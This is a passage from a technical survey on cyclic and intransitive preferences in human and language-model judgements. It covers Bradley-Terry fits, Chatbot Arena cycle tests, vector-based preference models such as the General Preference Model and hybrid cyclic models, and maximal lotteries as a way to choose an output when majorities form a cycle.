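The main reply to Regenwetter and colleagues is that their test shows only whether a transitive explanation can be rejected. Researchers can also model how people produce cycles and test whether that model predicts their choices better. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2020), in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, did this with a simplified version of a model from Tversky's paper. In effect, the model treats the log odds of choosing the higher payoff as a linear function of the number of steps between two gambles. For participant 1, the best-fitting line is 2.52 − 0.98 × steps, which crosses zero between two and three steps.

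| Steps apart | Participant 1 chose the higher payoff | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 82% |
| 2 | 65% | 64% |
| 3 | 42.5% | 40% |
| 4 | 15% | 20% |

A line with two fitted parameters comes close to reproducing the ten choice frequencies. It implies that the choice probabilities around the cycle of gambles a, c and e sum to slightly more than 2, so a person who chose by this rule couldn't be switching between transitive orders.

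*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) fitted this model to data from Tversky's experiment and four replications, along with a threshold model in which people switch abruptly from payoff to probability. It compared models by Bayes factors, which measure how much better one model predicts the data than another when each model's predictions are averaged over its possible parameter values. For 41 of the 116 participants (35%), the data strongly supported a version of one of the two models that violates weak stochastic transitivity over a model with no restrictions on the choice probabilities. For 27 (23%), the supported version also violated the triangle inequality. Conventional tests of fit gave lower counts, 34 and 18.

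The 116 include 26 people whom two of the studies screened out and for whom there are no data. In the three studies that tested everyone, the counts are 31 of 77 for weak stochastic transitivity and 20 of 77 for the triangle inequality. Results differed a good deal among these studies. Only one of the 18 students tested by Regenwetter and colleagues gave strong support to a model that violates the triangle inequality, compared with 11 of 30 participants in another replication. All of the studies used Tversky's gambles, which he designed to produce cycles.

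The same person's choices can support both camps. For participant 1, the two-parameter model predicts the data about 1,400 times better than the unrestricted model, while the mixture of rankings predicts them ten times worse than the unrestricted model. Yet the mixture also passes the conventional test, with p = 0.34. Both results can hold because some weights on the 120 rankings fit the choices closely enough that the test can't rule the mixture out, but most weights predict different choices, which lowers the mixture's Bayes factor. A more specific theory of how a person's order varies might do better, so the Bayes factor doesn't refute every transitive account.

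Ranyard and colleagues also checked whether cycles are predictable. In four of the studies, they or the original researchers used a person's choices in a pretest or another condition to predict who would violate weak stochastic transitivity. The data strongly supported a model with such violations for 20 of the 29 people predicted to show them, and for only five of 31 others. So the cycles are fairly stable in some people and not just sampling error. But an adviser with a fixed timetable would repeat her cycle too, so this stability doesn't favour intransitivity over shifting orders.

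People's preferences seem closer to transitive with other kinds of options. In *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025), 76 participants chose between ways of dividing a budget. Within each group of options, 69 participants (91%) had perfectly transitive preferences, but only 26 kept the same order across groups that the researchers had transformed to different degrees. The adviser's preferences are similarly consistent in one setting and shift between settings.

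The two explanations differ in whether more information would let a score represent the choices. No score that depends only on the meeting place fits the adviser's choices, but a separate score for each day does, so a model that knew the day could represent them. If participant 1 followed the rule about steps, no extra information about the person would help, because what counts depends on which two gambles are being compared.

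### Disagreement and changing criteria

When many people supply the comparisons, disagreement alone can produce cycles. If every annotator is transitive, the triangle inequality limits the weakest majority in a cycle of three to at most two thirds. A cycle also needs at least three different rankings among the annotators, since with only two the more common one decides every majority. If a large group ranked three answers completely at random, the three majorities would form a cycle about 8.8% of the time. Shared standards should lower that rate, and camps whose rankings follow Condorcet's pattern would raise it.

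Even a single careful judge can have intransitive preferences, because the criteria that decide the choice can also change from pair to pair. For example, a judge might rate three answers on three criteria and prefer whichever answer is better on more of them.

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A beats B on accuracy and clarity, B beats C on accuracy and tone, and C beats A on clarity and tone. The judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A every time, so the three probabilities sum to 3. If the judge added up each answer's points instead, all three would get 6 and there would be no cycle.

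Suppose a judge compares two options criterion by criterion, turns each gap into an advantage or disadvantage, and adds these up. Tversky proved that, with three or more criteria, the judge's preferences are sure to be transitive only if every advantage is proportional to the gap. If the judge gives large gaps less than proportional weight, as people plausibly do, there will be a cycle somewhere among the possible options, even if the judge ignores no gaps. Tversky also suggested that people are more likely to compare this way when they see the options one criterion at a time, and more likely to form overall impressions when they see one option after another. If he is right, an annotation form that asks which of two answers is more accurate, then which is clearer, and so on, might produce more cycles than one that asks for a separate rating of each answer.

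Researchers sometimes use this mechanism to make test data. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) took prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset with four answers per prompt and ratings on several criteria. For each prompt used, it picked three answers, each of which beat another on a different criterion, and labelled each pair by the criterion that made the preferences circular. The ratings evidently contain such triples, but no annotator made circular choices, so the labels don't show how often one would.

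### Attention that varies from pair to pair

Cyclic data can arise even when everyone shares one underlying order of value. In Xing's account, the log odds on a pair are the difference in value times the attention the pair gets, plus a default. Both the attention and the default can vary from pair to pair. Suppose three answers A, B and C have values 2, 1 and 0, and there is no default. If judges choose A over B and B over C 90% of the time but find A and C hard to compare, they might choose A over C only 70% of the time. The pair A and C then gets about a fifth of the attention that each of the other pairs gets.

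These are the probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 again, with a sum of 2.1. No mixture of rankings can produce them, yet nobody here has intransitive values, because the violation arises from people making more mistakes on one pair. A violation of the triangle inequality is therefore evidence of intransitive values only if people report their rankings without error, or at least with errors that don't vary too much between pairs.

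A majority cycle can arise when judges who see no difference between two answers default to one side of the screen. Suppose three answers are equally good and these judges pick the answer on the left 60% of the time. If the screen always shows A to the left of B, B to the left of C and C to the left of A, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a 60% majority. Randomising the positions removes this cycle. Without a default, uneven attention can't produce a majority cycle, because the better answer always gets at least half the choices.

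Choices can't refute this account. Xing proves that whatever values one assumes, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choices exactly. Evidence for it has to come from elsewhere, and he looks at an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The most sensitive person's log odds rose six times as steeply with the difference in angle as the least sensitive person's. If different annotators handle different pairs, variation like this would by itself make attention uneven across pairs.

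Response times in the same experiment fell from 2.2 seconds, when the bars were equally close, to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. They gave information about the size of the difference, while single choices gave almost none. Xing suggests recording response times in preference data, where they might help distinguish answers of similar quality from answers whose difference is hard to see. But judging angles is very different from judging essays, and a quick choice between two essays could also mean that the annotator didn't read them.

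### The Chatbot Arena votes

Xing's other test did find evidence against an exact Bradley-Terry score for 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, using 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs. (The full dataset has 57,477 comparisons between 64 models, and 31% of them were ties.) The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the squared size of the log odds. To estimate how much sampling error alone would produce, Xing simulated the votes 2,000 times from the fitted Bradley-Terry model. The simulated cyclic share averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% in only 5% of the runs, so the p-value for the observed 4.2% was 0.008.

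The result was as strong when Xing required 200 votes per pair instead of 100, and weaker when he required only 50 (p = 0.046) or counted ties as half a win for each side (p = 0.06). He argues that counting ties weakened the result because they pull all the log odds towards zero. That may be right, but a tie is also a legitimate judgement that two answers are about equally good, so the analysis without ties is not obviously more trustworthy.

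The misfit is small even before correcting for sampling error. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits per comparison, while a fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty. For an evenly matched pair, this loss corresponds to an error of about 3.4 percentage points in the predicted vote. Xing's rough correction for sampling error reduces the loss to 0.0013 bits, or about two points.

The test also does not identify any majority cycle. No single triangle of models stood out beyond what one would expect among so many. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) explains that log odds with a cyclic part can still be transitive, because majorities form a cycle only if the cyclic part outweighs the differences in score. For example, preferences of 70% for A over B, 70% for B over C and 75% for A over C also have a cyclic share of about 4%, but their majorities rank A first, B second and C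 third.

The votes on each pair of models come from many prompts and many people, so the result doesn't measure cycles among answers to one prompt. Voters' preferences could be transitive on every prompt and still produce a cycle between models, if one model is best at code, another at poetry and a third at advice. Or preferences could cycle one way on half the prompts and the other way on the rest, and the pooled votes would show no cycle.

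### Cycles among answers to one prompt

Most of the recent measurements at the level of single prompts use language models as judges, so they measure the models' consistency and not human preferences. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which presents a dataset of human preferences between long answers to questions, also tests language models as judges. When the models judged three answers to the same question, GPT-4o's choices formed a cycle in 4.7% of cases, Llama-4's in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5's in 15.3%.

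A judge that flipped coins would form circles in 25% of all triples. But the researchers count a triple as untestable when one answer beats both of the others before those two are compared, because the last comparison can no longer complete a circle. Coin flips would produce such triples a quarter of the time. If the published rates exclude these triples, the coin-flip rate to compare them with is one third, not 25%, and the three judges look somewhat more consistent.

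*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) looks for cycles on each instruction separately, using trios of models whose overall win rates are either close together or far apart. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) varies the order in which a Llama 3 judge sees the answers, so that a habit of favouring one position isn't mistaken for intransitivity. *ELSPR* (2025) attributes judges' cycles to answers so similar in quality that the judge can't tell them apart, and to answers that differ in style, where one is more rigorous and another more vivid. Only the second, a conflict between criteria, gives much reason to expect a majority cycle. A judge that can't tell three answers apart will produce cycles at random, in both directions, and repeated trials would show even splits.

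A model whose choices vary between occasions can also produce cycles without having a circular preference. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains cycles in a language model's repeated choices as a mixture of several coherent orders, much as Regenwetter and colleagues do for people. Suppose a judge uses either the order ABC or the order BCA, chosen at random with equal probability for each comparison. It always picks B over C, but it picks A over B half the time and C over A half the time. Its choices among the three options therefore form a cycle a quarter of the time, although both orders are transitive and no majority cycle exists.

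This makes circle rates hard to interpret for people as well. In Regenwetter and colleagues' experiment, one student's choices were circular in 55 of 200 triples, more than coin flipping would produce on average, yet they were consistent with a mixture of transitive orders. The student who violated the triangle inequality had fewer circular triples, 29 with one set of gambles and 46 with another.

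To find majority cycles in human preferences between answers, researchers would need many people to judge each pair among the same three answers. One hundred judgements per pair would be enough to detect majorities of two thirds, which would lie more than three standard errors above an even split. If the same people judged all three pairs, researchers could also tell whether a cycle came from disagreement between transitive annotators or from individuals whose own preferences were cyclic. Researchers can't do either with ordinary preference datasets, which usually contain only one judgement of one pair of answers for each prompt.

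## Models that score pairs or give each item several numbers

If no score fits, we can stop requiring the log odds to be a difference between two scores. A pair score s(a,b) belongs to two answers together, with s(a,b) = −s(b,a), and gives

P(a,b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(a,b))).

Bradley-Terry is the special case where the pair score s(a,b) equals r(a) − r(b). Without that restriction, s(a,b) can equal the log odds of any pair, so pair scores can reproduce every set of preferences in which no choice is unanimous, including all majority cycles. But, like an unrestricted link function, they rule out no pattern of preferences. A useful model has to restrict pair scores, but less severely than a single score does.

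### Fishburn's utility for pairs

Peter Fishburn, who also introduced monotone scalability, worked out a theory of this kind in 1982. It describes one person choosing between lotteries, each of which gives every item with some probability. The person prefers lottery p to lottery q exactly when

Σ p(a) q(b) s(a,b) > 0,

where the sum runs over all pairs of items a and b. Fishburn called this skew-symmetric bilinear utility. In ordinary expected utility, s(a,b) = u(a) − u(b), and the sum is the average utility of p minus that of q.

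Transitivity isn't among Fishburn's axioms. He replaced it with conditions on mixtures of lotteries:

- Continuity: someone who prefers p to q and q to r is indifferent between q and some mixture of p and r.
- Dominance: someone who prefers p to both q and r also prefers p to any mixture of q and r. The same holds with the preferences reversed, or with indifference throughout.
- Symmetry: suppose someone prefers p to q, q to r and p to r, and is indifferent between q and an even mixture of p and r. If a mixture with λ of p and 1 − λ of r is as good as an even mixture of p and q, then a mixture with λ of r and 1 − λ of p is as good as an even mixture of r and q, and vice versa.

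Fishburn proved that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when a suitable s exists, and that s is then unique up to multiplication by a positive constant.

The theory makes predictions even about three items in a cycle. Suppose a person's scores are s(A,B) = 2, s(B,C) = 4 and s(C,A) = 1. The person is then indifferent between A and a lottery that gives B with probability 1/3 and C otherwise, because 2 × 1/3 = 1 × 2/3. By the same calculation, B is as good as a lottery that gives C with probability 1/3 and A otherwise. These two indifferences determine the one for C, much as two probabilities determine the third under Bradley-Terry. C must be as good as a lottery that gives A with probability 4/5 and B otherwise, and if it isn't, no pair score fits the person's preferences.

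Preference datasets for language models contain no choices between lotteries, so developers can't run this test. The size of a developer's pair score depends on how often judges choose a over b, whereas Fishburn's theory treats each preference as definite.

### One vector for each answer

A developer could train a network to read two answers together and output their pair score. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, point out that the number of evaluations then grows with the square of the number of answers. A hundred answers form 4,950 pairs. The output also tends to depend on which answer comes first. Their General Preference Model instead reads each answer once, together with the prompt, and turns it into a vector. In two dimensions, if a has the vector (x₁, x₂) and b has (y₁, y₂), then

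s(a,b) = x₁y₂ − x₂y₁.

Swapping the answers changes the sign, as it should. With more dimensions, the model takes the coordinates two at a time and adds up these products.

Three vectors of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart, can represent rock-paper-scissors: (1, 0) for rock, (−0.5, 0.866) for scissors and (−0.5, −0.866) for paper. The pair score of rock over scissors is 1 × 0.866 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.866. The scores of scissors over paper and paper over rock are also 0.866. Each item therefore beats the next with probability 70.4%, and changing the vectors' shared length can give any other probability above one half.

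Bradley-Terry is the special case in which each answer has the vector (r, 1). The product is then r(a) × 1 − 1 × r(b), which is the difference between the two answers' scores.

s(a,b) is the product of the lengths of vectors a and b and the sine of the angle from a to b. The Bradley-Terry vectors all lie on a line above the origin, so we can order them by angle. In two dimensions, a majority cycle requires vectors that surround the origin.

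Vectors that don't surround the origin can still do more than a Bradley-Terry score. Take again the preferences of 70% for A over B, 70% for B over C and 75% for A over C. The vectors (0.549, 1), (0, 1.542) and (−0.549, 1) reproduce all three exactly, and the majorities form an order. More generally, if the second coordinate c is always positive and ρ is the first coordinate divided by the second, then

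s(a,b) = c(a) c(b) (ρ(a) − ρ(b)).

The number ρ ranks the answers, and c makes choices more lopsided for some answers than for others. A vector model can therefore fit better than Bradley-Terry without representing any cycle.

### What the number of dimensions rules out

Zhang and colleagues prove that 2n dimensions are enough to reproduce any table of pair scores among n answers. The proof is correct, but it works by storing the table in the vectors. Half of each answer's vector has a 1 in that answer's own position and zeros elsewhere, and the other half is the answer's row of the table, divided by two. Multiplying two such vectors adds half of the pair's entry twice, which gives the full score.

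Fewer dimensions will do, because n are enough when n is even and n − 1 when n is odd. Below that, the model restricts the table, and a standard count of free parameters gives the number of restrictions. For ten answers:

| Model | Free numbers | Conditions on the 45 pair scores |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 9 | 36 |
| Vectors with 2 dimensions | 17 | 28 |
| 4 dimensions | 30 | 15 |
| 6 dimensions | 39 | 6 |
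| 8 dimensions | 44 | 1 |
| 10 dimensions | 45 | 0 |

With two dimensions, three answers can have any pair scores at all, while any four must satisfy

s(A,B) s(C,D) − s(A,C) s(B,D) + s(A,D) s(B,C) = 0.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and D beats all three. Then s(A,B) and s(B,C) are positive, while s(A,C), s(A,D), s(B,D) and s(C,D) are negative. Every term on the left, counting the sign in front of it, is negative, so the sum can't be zero. Two dimensions can therefore represent a cycle, or an answer that beats several others, but not an answer that beats every member of a cycle. Liu and colleagues' four answers are an example, because y4 beats the other three, which form a cycle.

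Ordinary datasets can't test these restrictions, for the same reason they can't test the Bradley-Terry conditions. The main limit on a trained model is that one network has to produce the vectors for all prompts.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest that different pairs of coordinates may come to represent helpfulness, correctness or style. We can't confirm this from the pair scores alone, because rotating every vector by the same angle within a pair of coordinates leaves every score unchanged. Some rotations that mix several pairs of coordinates also leave the scores unchanged. We would need separate evidence that a given pair of coordinates tracks style, for example.

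### Where the General Preference Model's gains come from

Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model identifies the better of two answers. When they started from the small language model Gemma-2B, the Bradley-Terry model averaged 74.85% and the best vector model, which had six dimensions, averaged 82.29%. When they started from the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 90.56% and 91.90%.

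The test contains no cycles. Its pairs are isolated, so a single score could in principle get every one right. Representing cycles might still help indirectly, if cyclic preferences in the training data distort the parameters that a single score shares across prompts. But the results suggest that much of the gain doesn't depend on representing cycles. Zhang and colleagues normally rescale every vector to length 1 and multiply the pair score by a factor that depends on the prompt. In one variant they removed that factor and used two dimensions, which leaves each answer with only one free number, its angle. If all the angles lie within a quarter turn, the variant is equivalent to a single score with an unusual increasing link function. It scored 80.39%, about three quarters of the way from the Bradley-Terry result to that of the best vector model. Zhang and colleagues don't report how widely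 the angles spread, so cycles could have played some part.

The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* reports a second comparison on the same benchmark, with the same starting models and a version of the same training data. Bradley-Terry on Gemma-2B reached 79.76%, nearly five points higher than in the first comparison, and the two-dimensional vector model reached 80.99%, so the gap between them shrank from 5.5 points to 1.2. One difference is that the second comparison divided every model's output by 0.1 before computing the loss, while Zhang and colleagues describe this step only for their own model. This may explain the stronger baseline, though neither paper tests that.

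Training a two-dimensional model whose second coordinate must be positive would more directly separate the effect of cycles from that of flexibility. This model would have as many outputs as the General Preference Model but could never produce a majority cycle, so any advantage the unrestricted model kept over it would be better evidence for cycles. Neither paper includes this comparison.

Zhang and colleagues test cycles directly on four small datasets, of 216 to 363 instances, which they built by switching criteria between pairs of UltraFeedback answers. The vector model got 100% on all four, and Bradley-Terry got between 50.0% and 62.9%. A single score can get at most two of the three pairs in a cycle right, so its best possible result is 66.7% if all pairs count equally. Three of the four Bradley-Terry results are close to that, although Zhang and colleagues describe Bradley-Terry's performance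 as random guessing. Training ran for 50 passes over the data, and the test used different pairs from the same dataset. The experiment confirms that the vector model can learn cycles that a score can't represent, but it isn't evidence that people have such preferences, since UltraFeedback's ratings come from an AI system.

### Training a language model on pair scores

Zhang and colleagues propose General Preference Optimization, which trains a language model with pair scores. The current model produces several answers to each prompt, and the method averages each answer's pair scores against the others. Training then multiplies each answer's probability by the exponential of a step size times that average, and rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Repeating this moves the average of the successive models towards a mixture of answers that no alternative beats on average pair score.

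Suppose the model gives A 50% of the time and B and C 25% each, and the three form the rock-paper-scissors cycle with pair scores of 0.866. Their average scores are then 0 for A, −0.22 for B and 0.22 for C. One round with a step size of 1 changes their probabilities to about 49%, 20% and 31%.

An earlier method, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), uses average win probabilities, while this method uses average pair scores. The two can rank answers differently because pair scores give more weight to near-unanimous wins. An answer that beats half its rivals 99% of the time and the other half 30% of the time has an average win probability of 64.5% and an average pair score of 1.87. An answer that beats every rival 80% of the time has a higher average win probability but a lower average pair score, 1.39.

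Zhang and colleagues used both methods to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds. They then measured how often GPT-4-turbo, the judge, preferred the trained model's answers to reference answers on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. The length-controlled rate corrects for the judge's tendency to favour long answers. "Pair-score" in the table means General Preference Optimization.

| Preference model size and training method | Win rate, Bradley-Terry | Win rate, vectors | Length-controlled, Bradley-Terry | Length-controlled, vectors |
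|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 42.12 | 45.61 | 40.01 | 36.06 |
| 2B, pair-score | 44.20 | 48.25 | 42.21 | 37.74 |
| 8B, SPPO | 40.92 | 41.64 | 42.55 | 39.45 |
| 8B, pair-score | 38.56 | 41.54 | 40.37 | 38.98 |

In every row, the vector model has a higher raw win rate but a lower length-controlled win rate. Its answers were 17% to 65% longer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the vectors better capture the value of comprehensive answers, but the vector model may instead have learned a stronger preference for length. When they normalised the training for length, the two preference models had almost identical length-controlled win rates after one round, 45.55% and 45.51%. These results give little reason to think that representing cycles improved the answers.

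### A score plus a cyclic term

The Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, which *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) proposes, gives each answer both a score and a vector:

s(a,b) = [r(a) − r(b)] + v(a)ᵀ W v(b),

where W is a fixed matrix that makes the second term change sign when a and b are swapped. The motivation is an objection to the General Preference Model. Preferences may include both a cycle and an answer that clearly beats everything in it, and vectors alone may have trouble representing the two together.

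By the first part of the paper's theorem, a vector model needs at least four dimensions to represent some cycle together with a dominant answer, which agrees with the four-answer condition above. By the second part, for any fixed number of dimensions, some cycle rules out a dominant answer. The proof of this part has a gap. It uses answers arranged in a circle, with that circle copied into every pair of coordinates, and shows that no further vector beats them all. But longer vectors with the whole circle in the first two coordinates give the same pair scores, and the next two coordinates can then be used for the dominant answer.

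A different example does establish the claim, at least for exact pair scores. Five answers form a ring in which each beats the next two and loses to the other two, all by the same margin. Four dimensions can reproduce these pair scores, but only with five vectors that sum to zero. The pair scores of any sixth answer against the five then also sum to zero, so it can't beat them all. With two more dimensions, it can. If the model only has to get right which answer the majority prefers in each pair, four dimensions are enough even with a sixth answer that beats the other five.

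So the objection is correct but mild, since two extra coordinates fix the problem. As the paper acknowledges, the hybrid model is itself a vector model in which two of the coordinates are (r, 1) up to a constant, but it changes how easily training finds a ranking. In an experiment with artificial cycles and a dominant answer, again from UltraFeedback ratings, the hybrid and a four-dimensional vector model both learned which answer was dominant and then learned the cycle. The hybrid learned the dominant answer faster and ended with higher accuracy. A two-dimensional vector model never learned the cycle, as the theory predicts.

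The paper presents the two terms as the split of the log odds into score differences and a cyclic part. This is true only if the vectors average to zero. Otherwise the vector term also contains a ranking, because its average over opponents is generally nonzero and acts like a score for each answer. In the trained model with Gemma-2B, the average vector was about (0.13, −0.51). Its length is 0.53, on a scale where 0 means a purely cyclic term and 1 means identical vectors. The training loss doesn't enforce the split, because it fits only the sum of the two terms to the choices. The size of the vector term therefore doesn't measure how cyclic the preferences are.

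On preference benchmarks, the hybrid is slightly ahead of both alternatives:

| Benchmark and starting model | Bradley-Terry | Vectors, 2 dimensions | Vectors, 4 dimensions | Best hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma-2B | 79.76 | 80.99 | 80.79 | 82.20 |
| RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B | 90.46 | 91.14 | 91.08 | 91.99 |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma-2B | 55.93 | 55.32 | 56.40 | 57.63 |
| RewardBench 2, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.10 | 70.08 | 69.69 | 70.95 |

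Differences of about a point may not mean much. On RewardBench 2 with Llama, removing the unit-length constraint from the larger hybrid raised its average from 70.67% to 71.25%, above the best full model. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* emphasises the benchmark's Ties section, where each question has several equally valid answers. But the published percentages for that section are all multiples of 1/102, and the hybrid's lead over the best alternative is one question with each starting model. Ties also don't require a cyclic term, since a model can represent them with equal scores.

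The accompanying training method, Dynamic Self-Play Preference Optimization, changes the balance between the two terms over time. In round t, it uses

(1 + λ/√t) × score term + (1 − λ/√t) × cyclic term.

The aim is to learn general quality first and finer, cyclic preferences later. With λ = 1, the setting in the main experiments, the first round doubles the score term and drops the cyclic term. In the third and last round, the score term still has a weight of 1.58 and the cyclic term 0.42, so training never comes close to weighting the two equally.

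With the Gemma-based preference models, three rounds of SPPO gave length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval of 40.08% for Bradley-Terry, 40.25% for vectors and 43.00% for the hybrid. The hybrid with the changing weights reached 44.75% after the same number of rounds. With the Llama-based models, the corresponding figures were 40.56%, 41.14%, 40.62% and 41.90%. Under SPPO, the hybrid therefore scored 2.92 points higher than Bradley-Terry with the Gemma-based models and 0.06 points higher with the Llama-based ones.

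Varying λ with the Llama-based model is more informative. Setting λ to −1, which favours the cyclic term, gave 38.66%, compared with 40.62% for equal weights. Training went better when the cyclic term counted for less, at least in the early rounds. This is consistent with the idea of learning quality first, but also with the cyclic term being mostly noise. The judges in these tests were again language models, and one human annotator who checked 500 pairs agreed with the judge on 88% of them.

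### Making the cyclic part earn its place

*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) also writes the log odds as a score difference plus a cyclic part, but it forces the two to be orthogonal, so the cyclic part can't contain any of the ranking. For ten items, the cyclic part has 36 free parameters. The model limits this flexibility with a horseshoe prior, which pulls all of them strongly towards zero but lets individual ones stay large if the votes clearly require it. An extended version adds measured features of each pair, such as the difference in size between two animals, which can account for part of the ranking and part of the cycles.

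Fitting the model produces many plausible sets of log odds. The share of sets that satisfy each form of stochastic transitivity (weak, moderate or strong) is the estimated probability that it holds. Unlike benchmark accuracy, these probabilities distinguish a majority cycle from preferences like the 70-70-75 example. The probability that a Bradley-Terry score fits exactly is always zero, because the prior over the log odds is continuous. Researchers who want to test for such a score have to decide how small a deviation to ignore.

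In simulations comparing it with four other Bayesian models, including ordinary Bradley-Terry and a version of Spearing and colleagues' intransitive model, the new model recovered the components accurately, and its uncertainty intervals contained the true values about as often as they should. The model was also applied to two datasets on dominance between animals. It needs repeated comparisons among a fixed set of items, and its estimates for pairs that nobody compared are extrapolations. It would suit a study in which many people judge the same few answers, but not ordinary reward-model data.

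### Several scores instead of one pair score

A mixture of Bradley-Terry scores explains cycles without giving up scores. Suppose there are several orderings, each with its own score r_k, and ordering k determines a choice with probability π_k. Then

P(a,b) = Σ π_k / (1 + exp(−(r_k(a) − r_k(b)))).

Condorcet's annotators are a mixture of this kind, with three orderings and very large score gaps. The orderings may come from different people or from one judge on different occasions.

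Mixtures of Bradley-Terry models can't represent every cycle. Each component is equivalent to a mixture of rankings, so for any three items, the probabilities that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A must satisfy the triangle inequality, which means they sum to at most 2. With the three unit vectors for rock-paper-scissors, each of these probabilities is 0.704 and the sum is 2.11, so no mixture of scores can reproduce even this mild cycle.

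*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) fits such mixtures to the choices of seven open-weight language models rather than people. The models repeatedly chose between two of 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, whom to sacrifice in a runaway-car dilemma, which US city is larger and which isotope has the longer half-life. The researchers varied the wording, the order of the two options and their labels. They also added a probability that a language model picks at random, because language models sometimes decline to choose.

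The first test measured violations of strong stochastic transitivity to check whether one score with any increasing link could explain the choices. Even with the prompt wording and order held fixed, the test rejected a single score for every model on every task (p < 0.01). These violations don't establish majority cycles, since inmates judging rectangles also violated strong transitivity without any cycle. But there was at least one apparent cycle, in which GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

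According to the study, the mixture predicts held-out choices better than a single Bradley-Terry score. That comparison alone doesn't show whether orderings are the right explanation, because a mixture has many more free parameters. For 50 items, three orderings have 147 free score differences, while one has 49. Testing on held-out data penalises overfitting, but a flexible model can still predict better by capturing real structure that doesn't come from orderings.

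The fitted number of orderings gives some reason to doubt that a mixture explains the violations. The study gives rare orderings less weight in this count, so a count of 1 means that a single ordering accounts for everything. The count was 1.00 in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, although the earlier test had rejected a single score in those eight too. The mixture therefore doesn't explain the violations there. Some pairs may be harder to compare than others, as with the rectangles.

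The counts of 4.86 for OLMo 3 7B on city populations and 4.48 for Qwen 2.5 14B on half-lives are surprisingly high for questions with a correct answer. Different values could explain multiple orderings of jokes or moral dilemmas, but not of cities by population. The extra orderings may be competing guesses, or they may compensate for poor fit that has nothing to do with orderings. In the researchers' simulations, the method recovered up to four orderings well and became less reliable at five.

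For comparison, the study includes one set of human choices, from the Moral Machine experiment on whom a runaway car should sacrifice. The count for these choices was 2.57. They come from many people, whose disagreements could produce several orderings even if each person had only one.

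## Choosing an output when preferences form a cycle

In a majority cycle, each answer loses to the one before it, so no answer in the cycle beats all the others. An answer outside the cycle might beat them all, as y4 does in Liu and colleagues' example. Social choice theorists call an answer that a majority prefers to every alternative a Condorcet winner. When there isn't one, the instruction "produce the preferred answer" doesn't identify an answer, and a developer needs another rule for choosing.

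Suppose 20 annotators rank three answers as follows:

| Annotators | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 8 | ABC |
| 8 | CAB |
| 3 | BCA |
| 1 | CBA |

Of the 20 annotators, 16 prefer A to B, 11 prefer B to C and 12 prefer C to A, so P(A,B) = 0.8, P(B,C) = 0.55 and P(C,A) = 0.6. These majorities form a cycle, although each annotator's preferences are transitive.

If judges compare all pairs equally often, the win totals are 1.2 for A, 0.75 for B and 1.05 for C. The Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by these totals and gives A 0.61, C 0.41 and B 0. A system that maximises this score always produces A, although twelve of the twenty prefer C. If it always produced C, eleven would prefer B, and if it always produced B, sixteen would prefer A.

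### A lottery that no answer beats

The system could instead choose at random. Imagine a game in which two players each pick an answer without seeing the other's choice. If the first picks a and the second picks b, the first receives P(a,b) − 1/2 from the second. If they pick at random, with probabilities p and q, the first player's average payoff is

V(p,q) = Σ p(a) q(b) [P(a,b) − 1/2].

Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that in every finite game of this kind, the highest average payoff v that the first player can guarantee is also the lowest to which the second player can hold the first. Since P(a,b) + P(b,a) = 1, we have V(p,q) = −V(q,p), so the game is the same from both sides. The second player can therefore also guarantee v, which holds the first player to −v. This means v = −v, so v = 0.

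The first player therefore has a lottery p*, called a maximal lottery, with V(p*,q) ≥ 0 for every q. An answer drawn from p* is preferred at least half the time to any single answer or to an answer drawn from any other lottery. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to Kreweras and its systematic development to Fishburn.

In the example, the lottery must break even against each answer. Against A, it gains 0.1 when it produces C and loses 0.3 when it produces B, so C must be three times as likely as B. Against B, it gains 0.3 when it produces A and loses 0.05 when it produces C, so C must be six times as likely as A. The lottery therefore produces A with probability 1/9, B with probability 2/9 and C with probability 2/3. It also breaks even against C, since 0.05 × 2/9 = 0.1 × 1/9.

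Liu and colleagues prove that, when there are no ties, the lottery puts all its weight on one answer exactly when that answer is a Condorcet winner. The lottery can never mix just two answers, because one of them beats the other and so would beat the mixture.

With more answers, there may be a group whose members all beat every answer outside the group. The lottery picks only from such a group, a property social choice theorists call Smith consistency. If it could pick an answer outside the group, we could make a new lottery by redrawing until we got a member, or by choosing any member if the old lottery never picked one. The new lottery would tie with the old one's answers from inside the group and beat those from outside, so it would beat the old lottery overall.

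### Why the fit and the lottery disagree

Suppose A beats B by a large margin, B beats C narrowly, and C beats A. The fitted score counts every opponent equally, so A's large win over B puts A at the top. In a cycle of three, the lottery gives each answer a share proportional to the margin between the other two, so the same win raises C's share instead. C benefits because only B beats it, and choosing B risks a heavy loss to A.

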